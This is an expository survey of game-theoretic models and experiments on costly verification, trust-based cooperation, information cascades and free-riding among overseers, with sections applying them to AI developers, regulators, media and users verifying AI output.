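Trusters were common in all three games, but they raised cooperation substantially only where the temptation to defect was high, as in the prisoner's dilemma. They made little difference in the stag hunt. In that game, a defector paired with a cooperator earns less than another cooperator would, so players who always cooperate are safe from invasion without checking. Perret and colleagues found that players who checked helped cooperation start, and then unconditional cooperators took over and avoided the cost of checking. In the prisoner's dilemma, unconditional cooperators could not last, and nearly all cooperation came from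 players who checked.

This changes when players sometimes do the opposite of what they intended. Two tit-for-tat players no longer cooperate steadily after the first mistake, because each one's retaliation provokes the other's. A truster never learns of most mistakes. Suppose an honest partner makes a mistake in 2% of rounds. Over the 47 rounds after trust begins, an overseer who checks every round has a 61% chance of seeing at least one mistake. If the overseer checks each round with probability m = 0.25, the chance is 21%, and with m = 0.04 it is 4%.

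When players sometimes made mistakes, trust-based strategies raised cooperation in the stag hunt too. Their benefit in the prisoner's dilemma was largest at error rates of 2% to 3%. More frequent errors made trusters rarer and defectors more common, but trusters were still a considerable part of the population at an error rate of 5%.

Cutting m from 0.25 to 0.04 increased cooperation in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, where fewer checks meant less needless retaliation. It reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even though 4% is still above the break-even rates worked out earlier. Those rates apply only when everyone else is a truster. With the payoffs in the table, lowering m to 0.04 raises the exploiter's total against a truster from 8 to 34, and the truster loses more as well. Exploiters then do better than trusters once they make up 46% of the population, down from 75% when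 m was 0.25. Where a losing strategy can spread partway by chance, this lower threshold makes a takeover by exploiters more likely.

These simulations keep θ and m fixed, and a truster who has lost confidence in a partner never goes back to checking less. Perret and colleagues suggest letting both θ and m evolve. In that case, m would probably drift down while partners were honest, because checking slightly less than everyone else saves money, until exploiters could return. Letting players regain trust could preserve more cooperation after mistakes, but it would also give exploiters a second chance.

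### Users and AI developers

Unlike the models so far, *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the two sides different options, with users of AI systems in one population and developers in another. A developer makes either safe or unsafe systems. A user can always adopt, never adopt, or play tit-for-tat, adopting only while the system proves safe. She can also follow the trust-based rule or its mirror image, under which she stops adopting after three unsafe rounds and then checks only occasionally whether the developer has improved.

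In the main example, users and developers interact for 10 rounds. The user gains 4 per round from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The developer earns 4 whenever she adopts his system. Safety costs him 0.5 per round. If his system is unsafe, he pays a fine whether or not the user checks. The fine represents regulation.

They find three simple outcomes that can be stable when both populations are very large:

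| Developers | Users | Stable when |
|---|---|---|
| unsafe | nobody adopts | unsafe systems harm users |
| unsafe | everybody adopts | unsafe systems still benefit users, and the fine is below the cost of safety |
| safe | everybody adopts | the fine is above the cost of safety |

Nobody checks in any of the three, and the conditions don't include the cost of a check. If developers are reliably safe, a user who always adopts earns more than one who checks, just as unconditional cooperators earned more than trusters. Once users stop checking, only the fine can keep developers safe.

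Checks matter in reaching these outcomes. With a fine of 0.1, a developer earns 3.5 per round from a safe system. An unsafe system earns him 3.9 per round from users who always adopt, but an average of only 0.39 from users who check, because they leave after the first round. If every user either always adopts or checks, the developer earns more from a safe system as long as more than about 11% of them check. The other users, up to about 89%, then get safe systems without checking, and each user who checks would prefer to do the same.

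The simulations with this small fine follow that logic. When checks were cheap, developers quickly became safe, and most users settled on the rule of no longer adopting after repeated unsafe rounds. At a cost of 0.5, users stopped checking, developers turned unsafe, users resumed checking, and the cycle repeated. At a cost of 1, users adopted without checking until developers took advantage of them, then stopped adopting altogether. Bashir and colleagues conclude that regulators should keep checks cheap and fines meaningful, but their stability conditions indicate that the fine matters more. The fine of 0.1 is well below the cost of safety, so the safe outcome in the simulation with cheap checks is probably a long phase that would end as users slowly stopped checking.

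They also tried learning by trial and error, in which 100 users and 100 developers each tracked how well their own strategies had done and occasionally picked one at random. Safety was more robust under this kind of learning. When a check cost 1, enough users kept to the trust-based rule to keep developers' systems safe, and safety collapsed only as the cost approached 2. When users and developers chose at random 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers still built safe systems at a cost of 2. At that rate, random choice alone puts at least 6% of users on one of the three strategies that check, so checking never disappears.

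A developer in this model cannot earn users' trust by behaving well and then start cutting corners. An unsafe developer is unsafe from the first round, when the trust-based user is still checking everything. The results therefore show how a few vigilant users can discipline developers, but not how far those users could safely reduce their checks on a developer who was waiting for them to do so.

### When the agent has more to lose

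A truster treats a good record as a sign of what kind of partner she has, but a record can also justify fewer checks when every agent is the same. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Trust with Evidence*, works out the overseer's best policy towards an agent who has to make an effort to find out the right decision. His example is a visa officer on a fixed wage who should read each application carefully but could save effort by not doing so. The immigration authority can pay to check a file, give him less work or fire him.

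Suppose the wage is 2 per period, effort costs the officer 1, and a payoff in the next period counts 90% as much as one now. The officer doesn't care whether applicants succeed. If he always works, the job is worth (2 − 1)/0.1 = 10 to him. If a check finds that he hasn't done the work, the authority fires him, and he loses 0.9 × 10 = 9. Shirking saves him 1, so the authority has to check 1/9 of his files, or about 11%, to deter shirking.

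Now suppose the authority promises that after the next check he passes, he can keep his wage without working. That is worth 2/0.1 = 20 to him, so he has 18 to lose and the checking rate can fall to 1/18, or 5.6%. The promise also lowers the rate at earlier stages. If he has to pass four checks to earn the reward, the authority can check 10.4% of files until he passes the first, then 9.7%, 8.3% and 5.6%. The rate is again g/f, where his gain from shirking, g, stays the same and his loss if caught, f, grows with every check he passes.

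Paying the agent to do nothing is expensive, but the authority does so only once, after about 50 periods on average in this example. Until then, the promise of this reward saves checks at every stage. Ahmadzadeh calls this snowballing and proves that some such reward is always worthwhile, however cheap the checks and however costly the agent's idleness. If checks are very cheap, the agent has to pass more of them first.

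Only a check that the officer passes moves him towards the reward. An unbiased officer stays where he was during periods when nobody opens a file. Under this policy, the contractor who rewired five houses without anyone opening a wall would have earned no reduction in checking.

The authority has a second problem if the officer likes approving applications whatever their merits. Early on, it checks some approvals and some refusals to make sure he reads the files. As he gains trust, it stops checking refusals and concentrates on approvals. If his bias is large compared with the effort of reading, unchecked refusals raise his standing and unchecked approvals lower it. A long enough run of unchecked approvals ends in dismissal, even if every applicant deserved a visa and he did everything right. Ahmadzadeh shows that the threat of dismissal reduces checking by enough to make it worth carrying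 out.

The authority must also be able to commit to paying the officer after he stops working for good, because by then it would rather fire him. He can foresee this, so he won't believe a promise that the authority isn't bound to keep. Without commitment, the best policy replaces retirement with a lighter workload. The officer may skip the work for a while but must return to it later, which gives the authority a reason to keep him.

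### When the agent has less to gain

*The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality* (Li and Libgober, 2026) studies a company board that wants to make one acquisition. In each period the chief executive finds a new target and learns whether it is good, but he wants a deal either way. The board can pay to check a target before it approves the purchase, and if it catches him lying about its quality, it never makes a deal.

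Suppose a target is good with probability 20%. A good one is worth 10 to the board and a bad one 0, a check costs 4, and each period of delay reduces the value of any payoff by 20%. The board's best policy has a deadline in period 8. Until then, the board buys only if the agent says the target is good and no check contradicts him. At the deadline, it buys whatever the agent has found.

In period 7, a chief executive who admits that his target is bad gets a deal in the next period, which is worth 0.8 to him now. If he lies, he gets a deal worth 1 unless the board checks, so a checking rate of 20% is enough to keep him honest. In period 6, honesty is worth 0.8 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.67, and the board has to check 33% of the time. In general, if s is the probability of a good target, δ the value of a payoff one period later and D the deadline, the checking rate in period i is

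m = (1 − δ)(1 − k^(D − i))/(1 − k), where k = (1 − s)δ

This gives 53% in the first period, 46% in the fourth and 20% in the seventh.

Checks on the visa officer become rarer because he has more to lose, while those on the chief executive become rarer because he has less to gain by lying when he will soon get a deal honestly anyway. The officer earns fewer checks by passing them, and the chief executive by repeatedly admitting that he has found nothing good. In both models the overseer stops checking completely only in periods when she has agreed to accept bad work, either from an officer who no longer reads the files or from a chief executive who makes a poor acquisition at the deadline.

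Checks do not always decline in Li and Libgober's model. If a check costs more than a good target is worth, the board may start without any. When the chief executive claims that a target is good, the board sometimes refuses, at random, ever to make a deal, which keeps him honest. Checks begin later and then decline towards the deadline. Checking later is better because the prospect of a period in which the board accepts every good target encourages him to be honest in all earlier periods.

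If time is short and a bad acquisition is worse than none, the checking rate can rise instead. At the start, the chief executive risks losing later chances of a deal if he lies. In the last period he has no later chances to lose, and the board will not accept a bad target. If a check is cheap enough, the board therefore checks every claim that the target is good, however honest he has been.

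## What happens when overseers copy one another?

A client can copy a contractor's other clients instead of paying to check the contractor, but this works only if some of them have checked. If every client would rather copy the others than pay, few may end up checking.

Suppose clients decide one after another whether to hire the same contractor, and each sees all the earlier decisions. The contractor is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. Hiring an honest contractor or rejecting a dishonest one is worth 1 to a client, and either mistake is worth 0. A check costs 0.05 and gives the right answer 80% of the time.

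The first client has nobody to follow. Guessing gives her an average payoff of 0.5, and buying a check gives her 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, so she buys the check. Suppose it favours the contractor and she hires him.

The second client now believes there is an 80% chance that he is honest. If she bought an equally accurate check and it agreed, her confidence would rise to 94%. If it disagreed, the two results would cancel out and leave her at 50%. Hiring him is at least as good as rejecting him in both cases, so the check cannot improve her decision, and she copies the first client. The third client can work this out, so she learns nothing from the second client's decision and copies too. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* gives this argument for any positive cost, so a cheaper check would not help.

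After 100 clients have hired him, there is still a 20% chance that all of them are wrong. If five clients had each bought a check and pooled the results, the majority result would have been right about 94% of the time. The five checks would cost 0.25 in total, and raising accuracy from 80% to 94% would be worth a combined total of about 14 to the 100 clients. But the second client would pay 0.05 for a check that mostly benefits the clients who come after her.

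If checks were free, the clients would do a little better. The second client would use her own check and toss a coin if it contradicted the first client's decision. Clients would keep using their own checks until the numbers of hires and rejections differed by two, and everyone after that would copy. The cascade would then be right 86% of the time. More public information can lower that accuracy. If somebody published a report with 81% accuracy before the first client decided, no single 80% check could outweigh it, so everyone would follow the report and be right only 81% of the time.

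A long cascade is also easy to break. The hundredth client has seen 99 people hire the contractor, but she knows only one of them checked. If a newspaper published one more check of the same quality with an unfavorable result, her confidence in him would return to 50% and she would pay for her own check.

### When watching others costs something

A fee for seeing other people's decisions can improve those decisions, because it makes the early clients check for themselves. Suppose a client must pay 0.06 to see all the earlier decisions. Copying the first client is then worth 0.8 − 0.06 = 0.74 to the second, but checking for herself is worth 0.75, so she checks. The third client pays the fee, follows the first two if they agree, and buys a check if they disagree. She is right about 90% of the time.

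Every later client pays the fee and follows the majority of the first three. That is worth about 0.84 to her after the fee, compared with 0.80 when watching is free. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* calls the early decision makers in this situation sacrificial lambs, whose independence benefits the many who come later.

The survey also considers clients who get their own information for free but can pay a predecessor a small amount to explain what she believed and why. A mistaken cascade can still occur, because once earlier decisions are informative enough, a client would rather follow the last one than pay to hear the reasons for it.

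### When learning fails although checks are cheap

In the first example, learning stops after one check because the clients have only two options and every check is equally accurate. *Herding with costly information* (Ali, 2018) analyzes the more general case in which overseers can choose between different checks and some pay less to check than others. It starts from the idea that an overseer pays for information only if it could change what she does.

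How easily a check can change a client's choice depends on her options. Suppose each client decides what share of a large job to give the contractor. The right share is 1 if he is honest and 0 if he is not, and her loss is the square of the difference between her share and the right one. Her best choice then equals her confidence that he is honest, so a client who is 80% sure gives him 80% of the job. The next client can infer that confidence from the share, and any check would change her own choice at least slightly.

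A further check is now worth something to everybody, but it is worth less as confidence grows.

| Confidence before the check | Value of one more 80% check |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.042 |
| 94% | 0.006 |
| 98.5% | 0.0005 |

If a check costs 0.02, the clients stop checking once they are 94% sure, and they are wrong 6% of the time. If it costs 0.005, they stop at 98.5%. At any fixed cost, they stop before they are certain. Ali proves that for choices like this one, overseers are sure to learn the truth in the long run if and only if, for any budget, however small, some overseers can buy an informative check within it. These overseers can be rare and their checks weak.

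When overseers can only hire or reject, learning requires a cheap check that can change the decision of someone who is already confident. A client who is 94% sure of a contractor would still hire him after an unfavourable check with 80% accuracy, so the check is useless to her even if it is free. Ali shows that learning fails if every check that could overturn a strong enough belief costs more than some fixed amount.

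The most convincing result a check could give is what counts, even if that result is unlikely. Suppose a cheap inspection usually reveals little but occasionally turns up a forged certificate. A confident client may still buy it, because a forgery would change her mind. For learning to succeed in the long run, an affordable check of this kind must exist for every level of confidence.

A continuous range of options does not always prevent lasting mistakes. In one of Ali's examples, a person decides how much of her wealth to put into a risky asset that pays k times the amount invested if it is good and nothing if it is bad. With k = 2, a cautious investor puts in nothing whenever she thinks the asset is more likely to be bad than good, and small changes in her confidence then have no effect on what she does. If weak checks are cheap but strong ones are expensive, investors may wrongly give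 up on a good asset forever, but they will not invest in a bad one forever, because while they are investing, each weak result changes how much they put in.

The failure arises partly because each overseer ignores the benefit of her checks to later ones. Ali compares them with a planner who makes all the decisions and keeps every result. If weak checks are free, the planner eventually learns the truth even in a hire-or-reject problem, whereas separate overseers can fail to. But if every check costs at least some fixed amount, the planner also stops checking early, because she values later payoffs less than current ones and another check is eventually not worth its cost.

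### Buying a little accuracy at a time

Overseers can also choose how thorough a check to buy. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* presents a simple model in which each overseer estimates a number, such as the right budget, and bears a loss equal to the squared error. The precision of an estimate, ρ, is one divided by its average squared error. If each unit of precision costs 0.01, an overseer buys more until the saving from another unit, 1/ρ², falls to 0.01, which happens at ρ = 10. The first overseer buys a precision of 10, and everyone after her copies her estimate.

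Now suppose the cost rises with the square of the precision bought, so that the first small amount is almost free. Every overseer then buys a little, and public precision grows without limit, roughly with the cube root of the number of overseers. Doubling public precision therefore takes about eight times as many overseers. It would take only twice as many if each received a fixed amount of information for free.

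Burguet and Vives (2000), in *Social learning and costly information acquisition*, prove a result of this kind for people who see only a noisy average of past predictions. Public information stays limited if and only if the first unit of private information has a positive cost. They also find that people buy less information than would be best for everyone, and that giving them more public information can make them worse off.

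### Looking at the alternative

The clients so far have judged one contractor, whereas *Social Learning with Costly Search* (Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2016) studies people who choose between several options of unknown quality. For example, a car buyer sees which cars other people drive and can take test drives before choosing one. She learns exactly how good a car is by test-driving it, but learns nothing about the others. In the model, the first test is free, each further test has a cost that only she knows, and she can choose only something she has tested.

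Suppose there are two contractors, A and B, whose quality could be anything from 0 to 1. Half the clients pay 0.04 to look at a second contractor and the other half pay 0.2. Everyone looks at A first, and his quality is 0.6. Looking at B as well is worth 0.08 on average to the first client, so she does it if her cost is low. If she hires A, the second client thinks B is less promising, because the first may have looked at B and turned him down. Looking at B is now worth 0.05, so the second client also does it only if her cost is low. If she hires A too, looking at B is worth only about 0.03 to the third client. That is less than either cost, so neither she nor anyone after her looks at B. When A's quality is 0.6, there is a 10% chance that B is better and nobody ever finds out.

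If costs can be arbitrarily close to zero, this permanent mistake cannot happen. If there were a lasting chance that nobody had looked at B, looking would keep some value, and clients with very low costs would do it. Mueller-Frank and Pai consider the result surprising because each client who hires A makes looking at B less attractive, so clients might be expected to stop looking too soon. Once a client switches to B, nobody returns to A, because the client who switched must have seen both.

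In all three groups of results, overseers can become certain only if checks cost almost nothing. Since gathering information always takes some time, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* concludes that overseers are unlikely to reach certainty in practice. But the size of the error matters more to a client, and it varies widely. In the examples above, the error was 1.5% when clients could vary the size of the job and a check cost 0.005, but 20% when they could only hire or reject, even if a check cost less. Economists have also run experiments to test how willing people are to buy such checks.

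### How copying can make a run of hires more informative

Copying wastes information in all these models, but *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) describes a case in which it does the opposite. Overseers arrive one at a time in a line with no beginning or end. Each sees how many of the last few overseers hired the contractor, but not who they were or what they knew.

Suppose half the clients are in a hurry and hire a worker whether or not he is good. The other half are careful and hire him only if they are at least 80% sure that he is good. Half the clients of each type know whether he is good, and the rest start out 50% sure that he is. Everyone sees the last three hiring decisions.

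Antić and Pei prove that in equilibrium, a careful client without information hires a contractor only if everyone she observes hired him. If such clients never copied, 75% of clients would hire a good contractor and 50% would hire a bad one. A client would then see three hires in a row 42% of the time for a good contractor (0.75³) and 12.5% of the time for a bad one (0.5³). Seeing three hires would raise her confidence that the contractor is good to 77%, which is too low for her to copy.

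Now suppose these careful clients do copy. Once a good contractor has three hires in a row, everyone hires him and the run never ends. A bad contractor's run ends as soon as a careful client who knows the truth turns up, which happens one time in four. A client therefore almost always sees three hires in a row for a good contractor, but only 22% of the time for a bad one. Seeing them raises the client's confidence that the contractor is good to 82%, which is enough to justify copying.

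So each client is right to copy if and only if the others do. Antić and Pei show that when both outcomes are possible, everyone does at least as well in the one with more copying. A client's choice depends on whether others copy only if clients see at least two earlier decisions. If they see only the last one, a hire raises their confidence to 60% in this example, whether or not others copy.

Copying can also make runs of hires less informative if people hear of the contractor only by seeing a recent hire or by learning the truth themselves. After a period without hires, the next client to hire him must have learned the truth, so their choice is good evidence. Copying makes such periods rarer, and with them this kind of evidence. Antić and Pei find that this loss outweighs the gain when most clients would hire anyone they had heard of and few know the truth.

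In this model, a fixed half of the clients know the truth regardless of what others do, and they break up the bad runs. In the cascade with costly checks, by contrast, clients who copy would otherwise have had to check. If Antić and Pei's clients had to pay to learn the truth, a more reliable run would give them less reason to pay, and the bad runs would last longer.

### When overseers decide at the same time

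Overseers can also free-ride without seeing each other's decisions. Suppose k households share the wiring in one building. Any household can pay c to have it tested, and one test protects them all. If nobody has it tested, each household loses L, which is larger than c. The households decide at the same time, and each pays for a test with probability m.

A household that checks loses c for certain. One that does not check loses L if all the other k − 1 households also fail to check. In a mixed equilibrium these must be equal:

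c = L(1 − m)^(k − 1)

So each household fails to check with probability (c/L)^(1/(k − 1)). The chance that all k of them fail to check is that number to the power k:

chance that nobody checks = (c/L)^(k/(k − 1))

With c/L = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Overseers | Each one's checking rate | Average number of checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 6% |
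| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 8% |
| 100 | 2% | 2.3 | 10% |

A household on its own would always test. With more households, there is a risk that nobody tests, and this risk approaches c/L as their number grows. The households also pay for unnecessary tests, since on average more than two out of ten test the same wiring. Each household loses c on average, so ten lose 10c in total, when a single test would have cost c.

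The households could avoid both problems by choosing one household to check. That is also an equilibrium, because the chosen household would lose L if it didn't check, and the others have no reason to pay. But each would prefer someone else to check, and without an agreement or a rule they have no way to settle who does it.

The risk to the households was fixed in this calculation. If a contractor chooses whether to cheat, he responds to the total chance of a check. Take the numbers from the inspection game, with c = 1, g = 2 and f = 8, and suppose that each household gains b = 4 if anyone catches him. He is indifferent when the chance that at least one household checks is g/f, or 25%, however many households there are. But a household now gains from a check only if no other household makes one, so he has to cheat more often to make checking worthwhile:

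q = (c/b)/(1 − g/f)^((k − 1)/k)

The violation rate rises from 25% with one household to 29% with two and 32% with ten. Adding overseers therefore leads to more cheating and does not increase the total amount of checking.

The economist Mancur Olson made a broader version of this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action*. As Hila (2026) summarises it in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, each member's share of a collective benefit shrinks as the group grows, so large groups have to compel their members to contribute. Hila also cites Elinor Ostrom's reply that real groups often do better than this because their members deal with each other repeatedly and can talk.

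### Free-riders in a population

Perc and Szolnoki (2015), in *A double-edged sword*, examined how free-riding affects crime when strategies spread through a population. They placed criminals, punishers and ordinary people on a grid where each interacts with neighbours. Ordinary people neither commit crimes nor pay to stop them. In the main simulations, a punisher pays 0.5 in every encounter, even with someone honest, and collects a reward for each criminal, who pays a fine of 1.

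The three types can replace one another in a cycle. Punishers do better than criminals if the reward is high enough. Ordinary people do better than punishers because they save the 0.5, and criminals do better than ordinary people because nobody punishes them. Raising the reward for punishers helps them only up to a point. Beyond it, ordinary people become more common even though they don't receive the reward, because they have more punishers to rely on.

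Perc and Szolnoki then added punishers who pay only one-third or two-thirds of the full cost and punish correspondingly less. Punishing less helped them compete with ordinary people, who free-ride on punishment, but it also made them less effective against crime. Over much of the range of temptations, there was more crime than before. Crime did not disappear completely in any version with punishers.

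### Following how others treat someone

A client who hires a contractor because her neighbours did is relying on how they treated him rather than on how he treated them. *Imitative Trust versus Indirect Reciprocity* (Saavedra, Smith and Reed-Tsochas, 2013) compares these two kinds of information in a simulation of 100 people who meet in random pairs. In each meeting, one person can give the other a benefit or keep a tenth of that amount.

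Everyone has two scores. Her reputation score rises when she helps someone and falls when she refuses. Her trust score rises when someone helps her and falls when someone refuses. The person deciding whether to help looks at one of these scores and helps if it is above her own threshold. Strategies that earn more become more common in the next generation.

The population became cooperative when people looked only at reputation, but cooperation collapsed when they looked only at trust scores. Nobody loses by refusing to help when only trust scores matter, because a refusal lowers the other person's score and leaves the refuser's unchanged. Similarly, a contractor whose clients look only at each other loses nothing by cheating unless somebody notices and drops him.

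Some copying did little harm. Cooperation stayed above 50% for most mixtures of the two scores but fell below 50% when people used trust scores 80% of the time. When people used both scores equally, about 70% of the simulations ended in cooperation with low inequality. Inequality rose sharply at higher levels of copying because people who had already received help kept receiving it.

When reputations were hard to find, copying still led to more cooperation and less inequality than two alternatives Saavedra and colleagues tested, a coin toss and a rule of helping those who had received the least. A trust score carries some information as long as some of the people behind it looked at reputations. In this model, they see reputations for free, so the results do not show how many would pay to look.

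### Following someone who is paid to be right

A person may be willing to check on behalf of others if she gains from being right. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models commentators who advise users on whether to adopt an AI system. A commentator can either pay to investigate the developer, which ensures her advice is correct, or guess. Her reputation improves when users follow correct advice and suffers when they follow bad advice. Users either follow the advice or never adopt.

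From the payoffs in the model, a commentator does better by investigating when

cost of investigating < (share of users who follow) × (chance that a guess is wrong) × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong)

Suppose the gain and the loss are both 1, the commentator's guesses are wrong half the time, and 60% of users follow her. She will investigate if it costs less than 0.6. Having more followers raises this limit because she benefits from each one. In the shared building, having more households lowered the limit because the household that tests the wiring gets nothing from its neighbours. If the commentator's guesses were wrong only 10% of the time, she would investigate only if it cost less than 0.12, so commentators have the least reason to check when their guesses are usually right.

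Investigations also give developers a reason to build safe systems. Suppose there is no regulator, all users follow the advice, and a developer earns 4 from each adoption, while safety costs 0.5. If guesses are right half the time, safe and unsafe systems are equally likely to be adopted when nobody investigates them, so only investigations reward safety. They make it profitable if more than 12.5% of commentators investigate.

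Commentators can instead investigate the regulator, and users then adopt the system when the regulator is doing its job. Users learn nothing directly about the product, so an unsafe system still reaches them, and the developer builds a safe one only if the regulator's fine exceeds the cost of safety. Under a poor regulator, even a safe developer loses all his users.

Balabanova and colleagues conclude that media investigations could partly replace formal regulation if commentators have enough incentive and the cost of good reporting is manageable. Their evidence comes from the mathematical model and from single-round simulations in which language models played all four roles, so it doesn't show how real journalists or users behave. The model also assumes that bad advice always damages the commentator's reputation, but somebody must first discover that the advice was bad, and a user who adopts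 an unsafe system may not find out for a long time.

### Can copied delegation lock in low standards?

Hila considers people who delegate work to an AI system and decide whether to verify its output. Each may reasonably stop verifying if the system is usually right. In Hila's account, these separate decisions leave everyone worse off, whether people act independently, pick up signals from those around them, or follow institutional norms. Once it is normal not to verify, shared standards of evidence fall, and nobody can restore them alone. Hila calls this sociotechnical lock-in and describes it as a prisoner's dilemma.

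The argument draws on Thomas Schelling's work on thresholds. Suppose ten colleagues check an AI system's reports, and each stops once a certain number of the others have stopped. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first stops unprompted, the second stops because the first did, and so on until nobody checks. If the second colleague's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first would stop, so two nearly identical offices can end up with very different standards.

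Thresholds alone do not lock in delegation. If a manager made the first colleague check again, the last one to stop would see only eight others not checking and would resume, and the rest would follow one by one. For lock-in, delegation must also become harder to give up once people are used to it. Hila borrows this idea from the economist Brian Arthur, who argued that an inferior technology can become the better choice once enough people have adopted it and learned to use it. If using the system lowered everyone's threshold by 2, the manager would have to make the first three colleagues check before the others resumed checking.

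Hila's argument is conceptual and does not measure how often people verify AI output, whether they copy each other's decisions about verifying, or whether standards have fallen as a result. Hila proposes better communication among users and institutional rules that commit them to verifying. Such a rule would also determine which of the ten households has to test the wiring.

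## What do people do when checking costs money and others can be watched?

In theory, a heavier fine leads inspectors to check less and leaves the number of violations unchanged. A second prediction is that only the first in a line of overseers pays to check. Both predictions assume that people work out what everyone else will do. Most tests are laboratory experiments in which students play for small sums.

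### Thieves and inspectors

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) tested the penalty paradox on 196 subjects. Rauhut and Junker give a fuller account of what is evidently the same experiment, run at the University of Leipzig. Subjects first earned money in a quiz. Half then became inspectees, who could steal from each other, and half became inspectors. In each of 30 rounds, the computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each inspector was responsible for one inspectee and could pay 5 points for a check, which earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. The fine was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half.

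Here c = 5, b = 10, g = 5, and the fine f is either 6 or 25. Inspectees should steal c/b = 50% of the time under both fines, but the checking rate g/f should fall from 83% to 20% when the fine rises. The observed figures below are ranges covering the middle half of the rounds.

| | Low fine | High fine |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, sessions that began with the low fine | 54–66% | 33–46% |
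| Theft, sessions that began with the high fine | 64–72% | 44–52% |
| Checks, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Checks, sessions that began with the low fine | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Checks, sessions that began with the high fine | 54–64% | 42–56% |

In a preliminary analysis, Rauhut (2006, *Crime and Punishment*) estimated that the heavier fine reduced checking by about 15 percentage points, far less than the 63 that theory predicts, and reduced theft by about 21 points, where theory predicts no change.

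Inspectees would have earned more by never stealing, and inspectors by never checking. In the sessions that began with the low fine, inspectees later stole about 40% of the time under the high fine, and inspectors checked about 36% of the time. At those rates, a theft lost the inspectee 4 points on average (5 − 0.36 × 25), and a check lost the inspector 1 point (0.4 × 10 − 5).

The inspectors had little financial incentive to choose well. According to the 2006 slides, a point was worth 10 cents to an inspectee but only 2 cents to an inspector. An inspector who made an unprofitable check therefore lost about 2 cents on average, while a thief who stole at the wrong time lost about 40 cents. Larger stakes might have brought the inspectors' behavior closer to the prediction.

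Unlike the client, the inspectors learned after every round whether their inspectee had stolen, even if they had not checked. Even so, Rauhut compared the subjects' choices with a model in which players learn from experience and found that the subjects adjusted to each other slowly.

### Why the fine may have worked

Rauhut and Junker looked for an explanation by simulating players who track how often they have met thieves or inspectors and choose whatever would have given the highest payoff against that average. If the players make no mistakes, their average behaviour matches the mixed equilibrium, including the paradox.

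Rauhut and Junker then added random noise in two ways. In one version, players misjudge how often others steal or check, but respond correctly to their estimate. In the other, the noise affects the whole decision, so a player sometimes steals or checks when doing so is unprofitable. The second version produced results close to the human ones when noise and calculation had about equal weight.

This kind of noise pulls every rate towards 50%. When the fine rises, inspectors therefore check less often but still well over 20% of the time, and the extra checks make theft unprofitable. Under the low fine, they check less than 83% of the time, so theft is profitable and becomes more common. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational, contrary to the usual argument that it works only on people who calculate.

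Other kinds of noise would give different results, as they acknowledge. The payoffs also make the explanation hard to test, because the predicted theft rate is 50%, which tossing a coin would also produce. An experiment with a predicted theft rate of 10% could better distinguish strategic thieves from careless ones.

*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) changed the inspectors' incentives instead of the fine, with 200 new subjects. A larger reward for catching a thief raises b, so theory predicts less theft and no change in checking. Theft did fall, but inspectors also checked more. In both experiments, people responded to the other side's incentives, as game theory predicts, but also to their own.

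### Following a partner's record

Inspectors in these experiments met a new inspectee each round and could not look up how that person had behaved before. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2002) had pairs of subjects play three simple games. (Anderlini and colleagues later used almost the same title for a different paper.) In some sessions, a player could see what their partner had done earlier. In others, one player could send the other a free message ("cheap talk") about what they intended to do.

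Messages and past actions each led to more cooperation, more coordination and higher payoffs than in a control group that had neither. Which worked better depended on the game.

In a trust game run by Bracht and Feltovich, cooperation rose substantially when investors could see their partner's previous decision, while messages from the partner had little effect. In this game, an investor can hand money to an allocator. The money grows, and the allocator decides how much to give back. Before deciding, some investors received a message from the allocator, some saw the allocator's previous decision, and some got both. In theory, none of this changes what selfish players do. One likely reason that seeing the previous decision helped is that an allocator who keeps the money knows the next investor will see it.

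A record can also do harm if it conflicts with what the partner says. In *Words, Deeds and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich showed receivers a message about what the sender intended to do and the sender's action in the previous round. Some receivers also saw the sender's previous message, so they knew whether the sender had lied. Outcomes improved when all these clues pointed to the same action and got worse when they did not. Similarly, a client who hears a contractor promise good cable after a bad job may do worse than one who has only the promise or only the record.

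These records were free and showed exactly what the partner had done. The client would have a record this good only if someone had checked the contractor's earlier jobs. The experiments therefore show that people use reliable records, but not whether they would pay to create them.

### Paying to learn what a partner did

In *Trust, but verify?*, Goeschl and Jarke (2017) study a trust game in which some players must pay to learn what their partner did. One player chooses whether to trust the other, who then either honours or abuses that trust, and they play for a limited number of rounds. In the baseline treatment, the first player always sees what the second one did. Goeschl and Jarke's working paper describes 152 subjects in three treatments, which differed in whether players could see their partner's actions and in what it cost to find out.

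Perret and colleagues report that people monitored less when they had to pay for it, and less in later rounds. They compare this pattern to trust-based cooperation.

Another possible explanation for the decline is that information loses value as the game nears its end. In the example of the two electricians, a visit that could save five weeks of wasted work was worth its cost if there was at least a 5% chance that the partner had defected. With one week left, that chance would have to be at least 25%, and after the last week the information would be useless. So a player would check less over time even if her trust in her partner never grew. This explanation would not apply to a game that could always continue for another round, like the one in the trust-based model.

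### Watching others when everyone has the same data

*Learning Through Imitation* examines what people gain by watching others who face the same decision. In the earlier experiments, people watched the person they might trust. Here, groups of eight guessed whether an urn held six red balls and four green ones, or the reverse. They guessed 20 times, and after each guess every member received a new draw from the urn. At the end, a correct guess in one randomly chosen round paid $20 and a wrong one $5. The experiment had 606 subjects in six treatments.

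In two of the treatments, everyone could see all the draws. The best strategy was to count them and name the more common colour, which would have been right more than 99% of the time by the last round. In one of these treatments, subjects could also see one another's guesses. The guesses added no information beyond the draws, but subjects who saw the guesses were right about 5 percentage points more often.

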